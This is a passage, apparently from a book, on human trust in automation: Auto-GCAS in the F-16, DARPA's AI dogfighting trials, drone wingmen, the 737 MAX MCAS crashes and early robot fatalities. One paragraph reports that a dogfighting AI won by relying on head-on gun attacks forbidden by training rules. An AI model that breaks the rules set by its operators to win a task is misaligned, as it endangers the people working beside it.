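There were good reasons for that order, though it looks odd for a collision-avoidance system. A machine that takes the controls on bad information can cause a crash, as the MCAS software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner later did. A machine that interferes may save nobody, because pilots can turn it off. Many had turned off earlier warning systems, which gave too many false alarms. The equivalent for Auto-GCAS is a nuisance activation, in which the system takes the controls when the pilot is in no danger. In combat, a needless pull-up could spoil an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire.

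In 1997, the team ran flight tests to find out what pilots would consider a nuisance. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety so that the testers could tell whether the pilots had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The designers used the pilots' fear of the ground to set the machine's timing. A recovery was acceptable if it was aggressive and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a full recovery would still miss the ground.

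An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second with its wings level loses 125 metres of height every second. It needs roughly 210 metres to level out with a 5-g pull, so the pull must start by that height above the ground. The system may act up to 1.5 seconds earlier, when the aircraft is about 190 metres higher, so it may take over at about 400 metres.

A warning can't meet the same limit. Niedober and colleagues report that even a pilot who understands the situation needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery. In the example, a warning would have to sound at 460 metres, which most pilots would consider too early. They conclude that no warning system can be free of nuisance warnings, and that the designers had to automate the recovery to remove the human reaction time.

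Acting so late leaves little margin for error. The 1.5 seconds have to cover any errors in the aircraft's position, the terrain map and the model of the recovery. If the map in the example showed the ground 100 metres lower than it really was, more than half of the 190-metre margin would be gone.

Auto-GCAS leaves the pilot even less margin. A pilot who waits to see whether the system will act, and finds that it hasn't, has less than 1.5 seconds left to react but needs two. Nobody can therefore catch the system's failures by supervising it. Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would do for this kind of failure. The safe way to fly with the system is to pull up at the point where the pilot would have done so without it.

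### The test pilots

Fighter pilots did not want the system at first, even though it could save lives. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from a society of air safety investigators, describes "fierce resistance" to it. The slides also mention the crash of a Black Hawk helicopter that killed seven Marines and four Louisiana guardsmen, and include the question of why people were reluctant to use automation.

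In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots before the system entered service. All the pilots had flown with it, and their median experience with it was 2.5 years. They filled in an online questionnaire and gave interviews of up to an hour. The researchers also watched test missions and spent time with the pilots at conferences and meals.

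The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, according to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), which covers the same interviews. Pilots said the system didn't take over any sooner than they would have pulled up themselves. They also trusted it because they had seen it work reliably in tests, knew the recovery manoeuvre from training, and could use the chevrons to anticipate it.

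These reasons cover all three of Lee and See's grounds for trust. The test results are evidence of performance, and the chevrons and the familiar manoeuvre help a pilot understand the process. Purpose also mattered, as most of the pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers. Before flying with the system, some trusted it more because they thought well of the people who had built it. Pilots also said they would more readily trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it.

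Koltai and colleagues asked the pilots to mark their first and latest levels of trust on a graph of trust against the system's capability. A diagonal line represented calibrated trust. Eleven pilots completed the exercise. Most started well below the line, meaning they trusted the system too little, and ended just below it. The pilots called this healthy scepticism and said it was part of their training. Fifteen engineers who did the same exercise in the study by Niedober and colleagues also ended just below the line.

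The graph records how the pilots saw themselves, but it can't show that their trust was calibrated. Each pilot judged both his own trust and the machine's capability, so a pilot who badly overestimated the system could still have put his mark on the line. The pilots also placed the first mark from memory. All the participants had helped to develop or test the system, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made their answers more positive.

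Most of the test pilots said they would be comfortable with level seven on Sheridan's ten-level scale, where the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. That is one level above Patriot's automatic mode. The choice is surprising because pilots value control, but they were accepting this level for a single manoeuvre that lasts a few seconds and that they would have wanted to make anyway.

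### What lowered trust, and what might raise it too far

Several sources of distrust had little to do with how well Auto-GCAS worked. The researchers heard gossip that it had failed on an aircraft that crashed, but that aircraft wasn't equipped with it. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used a different system with a similar name. Age also seemed to matter. Pilots contrasted an older generation that flew "by the seat of your pants" with a younger "Nintendo" generation that was used to automation.

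Pride was another obstacle. The researchers encountered the idea that crashing into the ground "weeds out the weak", and some decision-makers believed that good pilots don't crash. Some test pilots thought the system would help their colleagues but that they wouldn't need it themselves. A pilot who believes this can trust the machine completely and still switch it off. The belief is also a poor argument when pilots lose consciousness, because that doesn't depend on how good their judgement is.

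The opposite risk is that pilots fly more dangerously because they rely on the system. Three of the 15 said that having it would change how they flew, and one said he was already more comfortable flying lower. The pilots disagreed about the chevrons because of this risk. Supporters wanted the feedback, which also let them pull up before the machine did. Opponents feared that pilots would use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Pilots who tested the system during development tended to want the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use tended to want them on.

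How much harm lower flying would do depends on how often the system works. Koltai and colleagues write that the designers meant it to prevent up to 98% of the ground collisions in past accident records. If it did stop 98% of them, pilots would have to get into such situations 50 times as often to lose the whole benefit, so a modest change in behaviour would still leave them much safer. But the 98% is based on accidents involving pilots who flew without the system. Pilots who fly lower because of it may face different dangers, including birds or cables that are not on any terrain map.

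### Pilots in ordinary squadrons

Test pilots are an unusual group, so evidence from operational pilots is more useful. Shortly after the Air Force began fitting Auto-GCAS, 142 operational F-16 pilots answered a survey. Richardson (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, used the data to test a standard theory that people's use of a technology depends on how useful and easy to use they find it. The results supported the theory for Auto-GCAS. In a survey of the same size, researchers found that trust in the system was related to the pilot's characteristics, what the pilot had learned about the system, and the situation.

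Only about 12% of the pilots, roughly 17 people, reported that the system had ever activated on them. The rest had to base their opinion on training, what others told them, and the fact that it had not interfered with their flying. Months without an activation show that nuisance activations are rare, which is relevant because the system's second requirement is not to interfere, but they don't show that it will act when it has to. The survey also measured what pilots thought and reported, not how they flew.

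The Air Force then funded a field study of how trust changed with use. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* announced it as a four-year project with operational pilots, starting with visits to F-16 bases. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year of interviews. Pilots generally received the system well and, in the researchers' judgement, trusted it appropriately. They kept some scepticism, but their trust grew as the system performed reliably, and especially as it saved lives.

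Two other findings help explain why faults and activations did not destroy that trust. When the system had a fault, pilots tended to blame the hardware. This protects trust in the software and is reasonable if a component has failed, but a pilot who always blames the hardware will be slow to notice a flaw in the program. The researchers also heard, unexpectedly, that activations did not harm pilots' reputations. Some people in the community believed that good pilots don't crash, so a pilot might have been ashamed that the system had to step in, and that shame would have been a reason to turn it off.

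Ho and colleagues also concluded from the interviews that the chevrons could change how pilots fly on operations, which supported the earlier worry. They did not measure altitudes, so they couldn't establish how many pilots had flown lower or by how much. Koltai and colleagues had proposed testing this in a simulator by giving the chevrons to only some pilots and comparing how low each group flew.

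### Saved pilots and the count of saves

Auto-GCAS has saved pilots, including a student who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre while training with the Arizona Air National Guard. His F-16 was heading for the ground when the system rolled it level and began to pull up. He came round during the recovery and pulled harder himself. Lockheed Martin has published the video from his head-up display.

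The people who tested the system have met some of the pilots it saved. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes one such meeting, with a pilot from an allied country who had lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training flight on 5 May. He visited the test squadron on 25 August and met its engineers and test pilots. An Air Force news story, Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, calls him one of the squadron's success stories.

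Such stories probably did more to build trust than a reliability figure could, because a pilot who thought he would never need the system has reason to reconsider after watching a video of a colleague fainting at the controls. But the only evidence for this effect is that pilots mentioned saved lives when they explained their trust. None of these studies compared pilots who had heard the stories with pilots who hadn't. ASASI lists other things that helped to build trust, including extensive interviews with pilots, a transparent design and repeated changes to that design.

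The count of saves has grown slowly. ASASI's slides, which the Air Force cleared for release in May 2017, list four. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. The latest dated figure is from 2 December 2026, when the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The company's web page gives the same numbers but still describes plans for 2019 and 2020 as future events, so the count may be several years old.

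These counts cover only saves, not aircraft that had the system and crashed anyway, so no one can calculate a success rate from them. Even if there had been no such crashes, 12 successes out of 12 would rule out only failure rates above about 22%, by the exact version of the calculation used earlier for clean records. The claim of 98% therefore rests more on engineering, flight tests and the analysis of old accidents than on the saves.

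Outside the US Air Force, people now complain that Auto-GCAS is arriving too slowly. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V without the system disappeared off the island's east coast with its pilot, Captain Hsin Po-yi. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that lawmakers pressed Taiwan's air force to hurry, and that the air force expects to finish fitting the fleet in 2028. Auto-GCAS might not have saved Hsin, though, because the air force said a computer failure could have caused the crash. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy also plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

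### From avoiding the ground to fighting

Pilots came to trust Auto-GCAS under favourable conditions. The ground doesn't move, and almost every pilot agrees that the aircraft should avoid hitting it. The system makes one familiar manoeuvre, and afterwards the pilot can usually tell whether it was necessary. A machine that fights faces an opponent who adapts and may try to deceive it. It may also have several acceptable moves at any moment, and it may kill the wrong people. If trust has to match particular functions, as Lee and See argue, pilots should have new evidence before they extend their trust in Auto-GCAS to such a machine.

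The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started the Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019, with close-range air combat, or dogfighting, as the task on which pilots would learn to trust artificial intelligence (AI). In August 2020 an AI program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. It relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The result was good evidence of the program's skill at the simulated task, but these attacks would have given a pilot flying near it a new reason to fear it.

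DARPA tried to measure trust by observing pilots in flight. In trials that it described in 2021, a pilot sat in the back of an L-29 jet trainer while a safety pilot in the front moved the controls as an AI program directed. It appeared to the pilot in the back that the AI was flying. Sensors recorded his physical responses while he worked on a separate task, managing a wider battle. Dan Javorsek, who then ran the programme, said the team could compare how often the pilot looked outside to check on the AI with how much time he spent on his own task.

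Recording how often a pilot looks outside is a better measure of trust than a questionnaire alone, because it captures checking as it happens. But a pilot who rarely looks outside may trust the AI, may be too busy, or may know that a human safety pilot has his hands on the real controls. It would help to know whether the pilot looks outside more often after the AI makes an error.

The programme then moved to the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that experimental software can fly. AI programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023, it fought practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch the AI off, but DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights.

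The safety pilots' restraint is encouraging because it shows that the AI did nothing they thought they had to stop, but it doesn't show that they would have been comfortable without the switch. There had been 21 test flights by then, and even if each counted as a clean trial, the record would rule out only failure rates above about 13%. The trials were not identical either. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way, so a pilot's experience of the AI on one flight applied only partly to the next.

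In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A for about an hour while AI controlled it. The Associated Press reported that he had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war. Kendall did rely on the AI during the flight, but the flight demonstrated its ability to manoeuvre, not its ability to choose whom to shoot. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg each hit the aircraft they aimed at, but they had misidentified it.

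Some companies expect trust to lead to less human control. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a panel about defence against drones, where Michael Hiatt of the weapons company Epirus described people starting "in the loop" and eventually ending up outside it. He stressed that operators who have only seconds must be able to trust their weapon. The same applies to the button on the air-defence console described earlier, but the need for a reliable machine does not show that any given machine is reliable.

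### One unreliable drone among four

A pilot in charge of several uncrewed aircraft has to decide how far to trust each one. In laboratory experiments, one unreliable machine has sometimes lowered people's trust in the reliable machines beside it, which researchers call the pull-down effect. If fighter pilots reacted the same way, one faulty drone could lead them to stop using the whole group.

Joseph Lyons, who had also worked on the Auto-GCAS studies, and his colleagues tested this with 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes the experiment. In each of six scenarios, the pilot flew with four drones, watched them for errors, reported anything unusual, and chose one to strike a ground target. Four of the scenarios included an unreliable drone, and in the other two all the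 drones worked perfectly.

The unreliable drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others. They seemed to judge each drone separately. The unreliable drone did increase their workload, but pilots who trusted the drones more reported less workload. The researchers had also given some drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, to see whether this would keep distrust from spreading, but these changes made no clear difference.

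With only 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a small pull-down effect, and Lyons said other researchers needed to repeat the study. The result is still a useful warning against applying findings from students to professionals. Experienced pilots are used to judging each member of a formation individually, and they may judge drones the same way.

Pilots in the simulator were right to keep trusting the other drones, because those drones really were reliable. In a real formation, whether they should do so depends on why the first drone failed. A damaged sensor on one drone is little reason to distrust the other three. But if the fault is in software that all four share, the first drone's error is good reason to distrust the rest, and a pilot who judged each drone separately would trust them too much. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a similar problem when several batteries made the same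 mistake. Pilots would therefore need to know why a drone had failed, which they may not be able to tell from the cockpit.

### Uncrewed wingmen in 2026

The Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its fighters. The first two, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, flew in 2025, and both were candidates for a production order in February 2026, according to an AIAA news summary.

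In the same month, the YFQ-42A flew its first semi-autonomous mission, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026). A person at a ground station switched on autonomy software from Collins Aerospace and sent the aircraft commands for more than four hours. General Atomics says the aircraft carried them out with high accuracy. On 6 April, a YFQ-42A prototype was lost shortly after take-off.

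The February flight shows that the software can follow instructions, but it is weak evidence about trust between pilots and wingmen. The press release comes from the manufacturer and reports no measure of trust. The operator was on the ground, so he was in no danger of a collision and did not depend on the aircraft to protect him. A fighter pilot with an armed wingman nearby could be harmed by its mistakes, and would lose its protection if it were absent.

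The pilot would also have less attention to spare. *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (Sampson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 BAE Systems presented a helmet display meant to let a fighter pilot act as a one-person command centre. A display can make it easier to check on a drone wingman, but each check takes time away from flying and fighting. In the simulator study, the pilots had more work when a drone was unreliable, which is when checking matters most.

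Kendall, by then out of office, said that month that simulations and exercises would be key to building trust between operators and these aircraft. Practice did help the test pilots, who trusted Auto-GCAS more as they saw it work. But the Patriot crews also practised, and in their drills they learned to trust a system that would mislabel friendly aircraft. Exercises with wingmen will build calibrated trust only if the wingmen sometimes fail in ways that resemble the real aircraft's failures.

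Pilots may also have to learn how more than one program behaves in the same aircraft. The Air Force wants autonomy software that can move between airframes, and in 2025 General Atomics flew a drone that switched in the air between the company's own program and one from Shield AI. The drone would have looked the same from the outside after the switch, but a pilot who had spent months learning when to trust the first program would have had little basis for trusting the second.

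## Airline pilots and the Boeing 737 MAX

Most airline pilots who flew the Boeing 737 MAX before November 2018 had never heard of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could lower the aircraft's nose. F-16 pilots, by contrast, knew that Auto-GCAS could take the controls, and the chevrons showed them when it was about to. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* describes MCAS as "largely unknown" before the first of two crashes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused MCAS to trim the nose down repeatedly. The night before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed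 safely.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. During design, Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was already high. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing added MCAS to reduce this nose-up tendency.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust its angle, or "trim" the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the original design in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS became active when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted, and the angle of attack passed a threshold. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each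 side, but a high reading from one of them was enough to meet the last condition.

MCAS then trimmed the nose down for up to about ten seconds. A pilot could stop or reverse this with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot had finished trimming, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. A working sensor's reading would fall as the nose came down, and MCAS would move the stabilizer back. If the sensor always read too high, the cycle could repeat indefinitely.

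The crew could stop MCAS by flipping two cutout switches that disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor. This also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so the crew then had to adjust the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand. Extending the flaps would also stop MCAS, but a pilot who hadn't heard of MCAS had no reason to know that.

### The flight that landed

The Lion Air aircraft was less than three months old and had shown speed and altitude faults for several days. On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the sensor on its left side. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the replacement was a used part that read 21 degrees too high. Investigators blamed a Florida repair company, Xtra Aerospace, for miscalibrating it, according to Malaysiakini. Xtra said it disagreed with US regulators' findings about its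 work. The engineer should have caught the error in an installation test, but he recorded no readings, and the test photographs he gave investigators showed a different aircraft.

On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and never stopped. The two pilots' displays disagreed about speed and altitude. After the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down, and the crew countered it several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned the trim off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

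Switching the power back on showed the captain that something was driving the electric trim, although he could not have learned what it was from the manual or his training. He therefore had good reason to distrust the automatic trim on that flight, and he acted on it.

The captain's report to the engineers in Jakarta was less useful because it mentioned the disagreeing displays and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches. The aircraft also had no working alert for disagreement between its two angle-of-attack sensors. The engineers flushed part of the air-pressure system, cleaned a connector, and released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. If the captain had known that a bad angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated trimming, he might have reported the trimming, and the engineers might have checked the sensor.

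### Lion Air 610

The next crew took off a few hours later. The cockpit recorder captured no discussion of the previous flight's faults, which were in the aircraft's log. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted. Within 40 seconds, the first officer had announced that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, and he soon had to ask a controller how high they were.

When the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps again, which stopped MCAS for almost two minutes, though the crew did not know that the flaps had stopped it. The flaps then retracted a second time, with no recorded discussion, and MCAS started again at once.

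Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain countered it with the electric trim, usually for three to seven seconds at a time, and kept the aircraft close to 5,000 feet. Meanwhile, the first officer took more than a minute to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, then read it aloud while controllers gave the flight seven new headings in about five minutes. The checklist addressed a real fault, but not the MCAS activations that soon led to the fatal crash.

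The captain then handed control to the first officer. KNKT's timeline includes no briefing about the trim. In the last 54 seconds of the recording, the automatic system trimmed the nose down for about 24 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed it up for only about ten. He had to pull harder and harder on the column, reaching 93 pounds of force. When he told the captain that the aircraft was flying down, the captain, who was talking to a controller, answered "it's ok". The first officer was right to be alarmed, but he seems not to have identified the cause.

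### Ethiopian Airlines 302

By March 2019, pilots had some information about the fault. On 7 November 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ordered a change to the flight manual that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them in that position. Regulators in other countries, including Ethiopia, also ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but, according to Aviation Week, did not require formal training.

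Shortly after the Ethiopian aircraft left the ground, its left sensor reading rose to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees more than the right. The NTSB thinks a bird probably hit the sensor. The stick shaker activated, the pilots' displays disagreed, and a master caution alert came on. After the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly countered it. He fully countered the second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and apparently set them to cutout.

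This was close to the procedure in the instructions. But with the electric trim off and the nose still trimmed down, the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. According to The Independent's account of the preliminary report, they couldn't correct the trim by hand because the aircraft was flying too fast. They apparently restored the power and made two very short electric trim inputs 32 seconds before impact. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

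Turning the power back on was not a sign that they trusted MCAS. They needed the electric motor, and MCAS used the same motor.

| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in left sensor | about 20° | about 20° | about 59° |
| What pilots could know about the fault | nothing from manual or training | nothing from manual or training | written instructions |
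| Cutout switches | set, tested, set again | not used | set, then apparently reversed |
| Outcome | landed | 189 deaths | 157 deaths |

The Ethiopian crew seem to have recognised a trim problem within a few minutes, while the crew of Lion Air 610 never did. The written instructions probably helped, although the crews also differed in other ways. The first Lion Air crew found the switches without them. Disclosure was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe landing, but a crew without it had to work out the fault for themselves.

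### The pilots Boeing had assumed

Before the FAA could approve the aircraft, Boeing had to classify the severity of an unintended MCAS activation. It chose "major", a class for failures that might reduce the crew's control or increase their workload. This class is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so its safety requirements are less strict.

The choice depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the trim movement, counter it with normal use of the controls, and immediately re-trim to relieve the forces on the column. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes setting the cutout switches. FAA guidance also assumed "immediate action" by the pilot, so that high control forces would not last long.

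Boeing had pilots assess the failure in a simulator. The simulator moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier, and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor, so there was no stick shaker and no disagreement between the displays. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to test how pilots responded to MCAS, whatever had triggered it. This weakened the test, because a faulty sensor also causes distractions that change how pilots respond.

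The flight data allow a rough check of the assumption. The Lion Air 610 captain began trimming up about 11 seconds after the first automatic movement started, and on Ethiopian 302 this took about 12 seconds. On the flight that landed, the crew countered several movements before they understood what was happening. None of the three crews responded to the first movement with the runaway stabilizer procedure. The sample is small, but these crews faced the real fault, and the NTSB found that none of their responses matched the assumptions.

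MCAS also didn't look much like a runaway. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway by its "continuous" movement, but MCAS stopped after about ten seconds or whenever a pilot used the trim switches. On Lion Air 610, the automatic trim also ran briefly while the flaps were out, when MCAS could not have been active, so a moving trim wheel was not clear evidence of a fault.

The other alarms pointed to different problems. A stick shaker warns that the aircraft is close to a stall, and pilots are supposed to run the airspeed checklist when their speed readings disagree. On the Lion Air flight, a recorded voice warned of low airspeed while both pilots' displays showed more than 300 knots. Just afterward, the markings for minimum and maximum speed merged on the captain's display, leaving him no safe speed to aim for. The NTSB cited research in which several competing alerts narrowed people's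 attention and delayed their responses. It recommended that the FAA require aircraft makers to consider all the alerts a failure can cause, and that the FAA develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots.

Patriot's developers had also relied on operators to correct the machine without testing whether they could. Both those operators and the 737 MAX pilots had too little information to do so.

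### Reliance without an opinion

KNKT found that the flight manual and crew training didn't mention MCAS. Pilots still relied on it whenever they flew a MAX by hand with the flaps up. They neither trusted nor distrusted it, because they didn't know it was there. They had none of Lee and See's grounds for trust, since they couldn't judge the purpose of MCAS, understand how it worked, or connect anything the aircraft did with the system's performance.

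A pilot could trust the aircraft as a whole, but its record was a poor guide to the danger from MCAS. The Lion Air aircraft had completed 443 flight cycles. MCAS would rarely have had reason to act during flights with accurate sensors, so those flights revealed almost nothing about what it would do with a false reading. In Blatter's terms, fear would have been fitting for a pilot who took off with the bad sensor, but warranted only once the control column began to shake and gave him evidence of the danger.

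Investigators for the US House of Representatives put much of the blame on secrecy. Their final report accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment", according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* summarises the charge that Boeing withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots, yet expected pilots to deal with its malfunctions. The committee also called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Only the Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, but KNKT independently confirmed that the manuals left MCAS out.

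Pilots can't study every piece of software on an airliner, and one procedure for any runaway stabilizer is easier to remember than one for each cause. The first Lion Air crew showed that the general procedure could work. These are reasonable grounds for leaving some systems out of a manual, but they are much weaker for a system that can repeatedly move a main control surface because one sensor is wrong. A short description could have told pilots that the movement would pause and return, that extended flaps would stop it, and that engineers should check the sensor afterwards.

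### How far the crews were responsible

Flightradar24 reports that Ethiopia's investigators named the activation of MCAS alone as the probable cause of the second crash. American and French investigators objected that this left out the crew's role. The NTSB argued that the pilots could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. It also called Ethiopia's criticism that MCAS documentation was missing misleading, since Boeing had sent the information to all MAX operators four months before the crash. France's BEA (2023) agreed that MCAS contributed but asked for a better analysis of the crew's performance.

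Part of this criticism is fair. A crew normally controls the plane's speed, and the high speed prevented the Ethiopian pilots from trimming by hand. They also turned the electric trim back on, against the instructions, and then used it only briefly. Longer inputs might have relieved the pressure on the column, as the captain's had on Lion Air 610.

Assessors had also noted in the Lion Air pilots' training records that the first officer had trouble with manual flying and stall recovery, and that the captain needed to improve his teamwork, though he had passed all his checks. These remarks fit the last minute of the flight rather well. But investigators look closely at such records only after a crash, and KNKT's list does not show how many pilots with similar remarks fly safely for years. Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that KNKT attributed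 the crash to a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

The NTSB's two positions are compatible. A more skilled crew might have survived either flight, and Boeing may still have been wrong to rely on crews to do so. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, experts generally agree that designers should limit the consequences of human error. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman at the time, said the crews ["did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would"]. If MCAS had compared the two sensors, neither crew would have had to counteract it.

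### The redesign and the return to service

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months after the second crash. Boeing described three changes to MCAS in its statement on the Lion Air report. MCAS now turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree. It activates only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overcome its effect with the control column.

The first change would have kept MCAS off on all three flights, since the sensors disagreed by at least 20 degrees. The other two provide protection if both sensors are wrong in the same way. The captain of Lion Air 610 countered repeated activations for more than five minutes, so he would very probably have coped with a single one. Boeing claimed that its changes would prevent the conditions of that accident "from ever happening again". The claim is credible for repeated MCAS activation caused by one bad sensor.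 But changing MCAS alone doesn't stop a bad sensor from causing a false stall warning and disagreeing displays, and a crew may have to sort through those alarms.

Boeing also revised its manuals and training. Good Morning America reported that regulators and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met in London in September 2020 to review the proposed training. Pilots had to train in a simulator before they could fly the MAX again. This let them practise recognising the fault before they had to deal with it in the air, which the Ethiopian crew's written instructions could not do.

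The MAX's return to service is weak evidence that pilots and passengers trust the aircraft. During the grounding, nobody could choose whether to fly on one. Afterwards, a pilot who refused to fly it might have risked their job, and a passenger might have chosen a flight for its price without knowing the aircraft type. Full cabins would therefore be stronger evidence that people rely on the aircraft than that they trust it. A more useful test for pilots would be to reproduce the sensor fault and all its alarms in a simulator and record how long they take to find the cutout switches.

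## Factory workers and industrial robots

In January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old operator at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, became the first person known to have been killed by a robot. Unlike the pilots of the 737 MAX, Williams knew about the machine, because he was one of its three operators. It was a five-storey storage system in which a robotic vehicle fetched castings from the shelves.

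Accounts differ on why Williams was within the robot's reach. Judge Sullivan of the Michigan Court of Appeals wrote that he had entered the third level to investigate a malfunction. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the robot was working too slowly and Williams was taking a part from a storage bin himself. In both accounts, he was there because the robot wasn't doing its job properly, and it could still move. Its arm hit him on the head and killed him instantly.

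His family claimed in court that the robot had no safety mechanisms and made no warning noise. If so, it could not detect a person in its path, and a man facing the shelves had little chance of noticing it. A jury ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay the family $10 million, but the award doesn't show which of their claims the jury accepted. Litton paid a settlement and tried to recover the money from Ford, but the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against it.

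Kenji Urada died at a Kawasaki plant in Japan in 1981. *Robot-Related Fatality Involving a U.S. Manufacturing Plant Employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes a death that matches his but does not name the victim. A repairman climbed over a safety fence while a robot was running, and the robot pushed him into a grinding machine. Urada's workplace therefore had a safety fence, which Williams's apparently lacked. But the fence could protect only people who stayed behind it, and the robot evidently did not react to the man who had crossed it.

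### Why experienced workers went in

The best-documented early case is a third death, in Michigan in July 1984, which Sanderson and colleagues investigated for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. The victim was 34 and had operated die-casting machines for 15 years. His robot took each casting out of the machine, dipped it in a tank and put it in a press, in a cycle of 27 steps that lasted about a minute. He had finished the robot manufacturer's one-week course three weeks earlier. He had been warned, both on the course and by his colleagues, not to enter the robot's working area while it was running.

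He went in anyway, probably to clear scrap metal from the floor, since he had an air hose with him. The barrier was a pair of horizontal rails with a gate connected to the robot's controls. It had a 32-inch gap at one end and a 19-inch gap at the other, so he could have walked in without touching the gate. The back of the robot swung round and pinned him against a steel post. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. The operator of the next machine heard the hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes, became curious, and found him. The worker died five days later.

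The company had installed the post to stop the arm if it moved erratically, but the post also created a place where the robot could crush someone. Neither the victim nor the managers had recognised this danger. The victim may have been wary of the gripper in front of him and not thought about the back of the machine.

Sanderson and colleagues wrote that the worker's own behaviour may have been the major factor in his death. That is hard to accept as the main explanation, because other workers had already seen him inside the robot's work area while the robot was running, and the company had left two openings that anyone could walk through. The company fenced off the openings only after he died.

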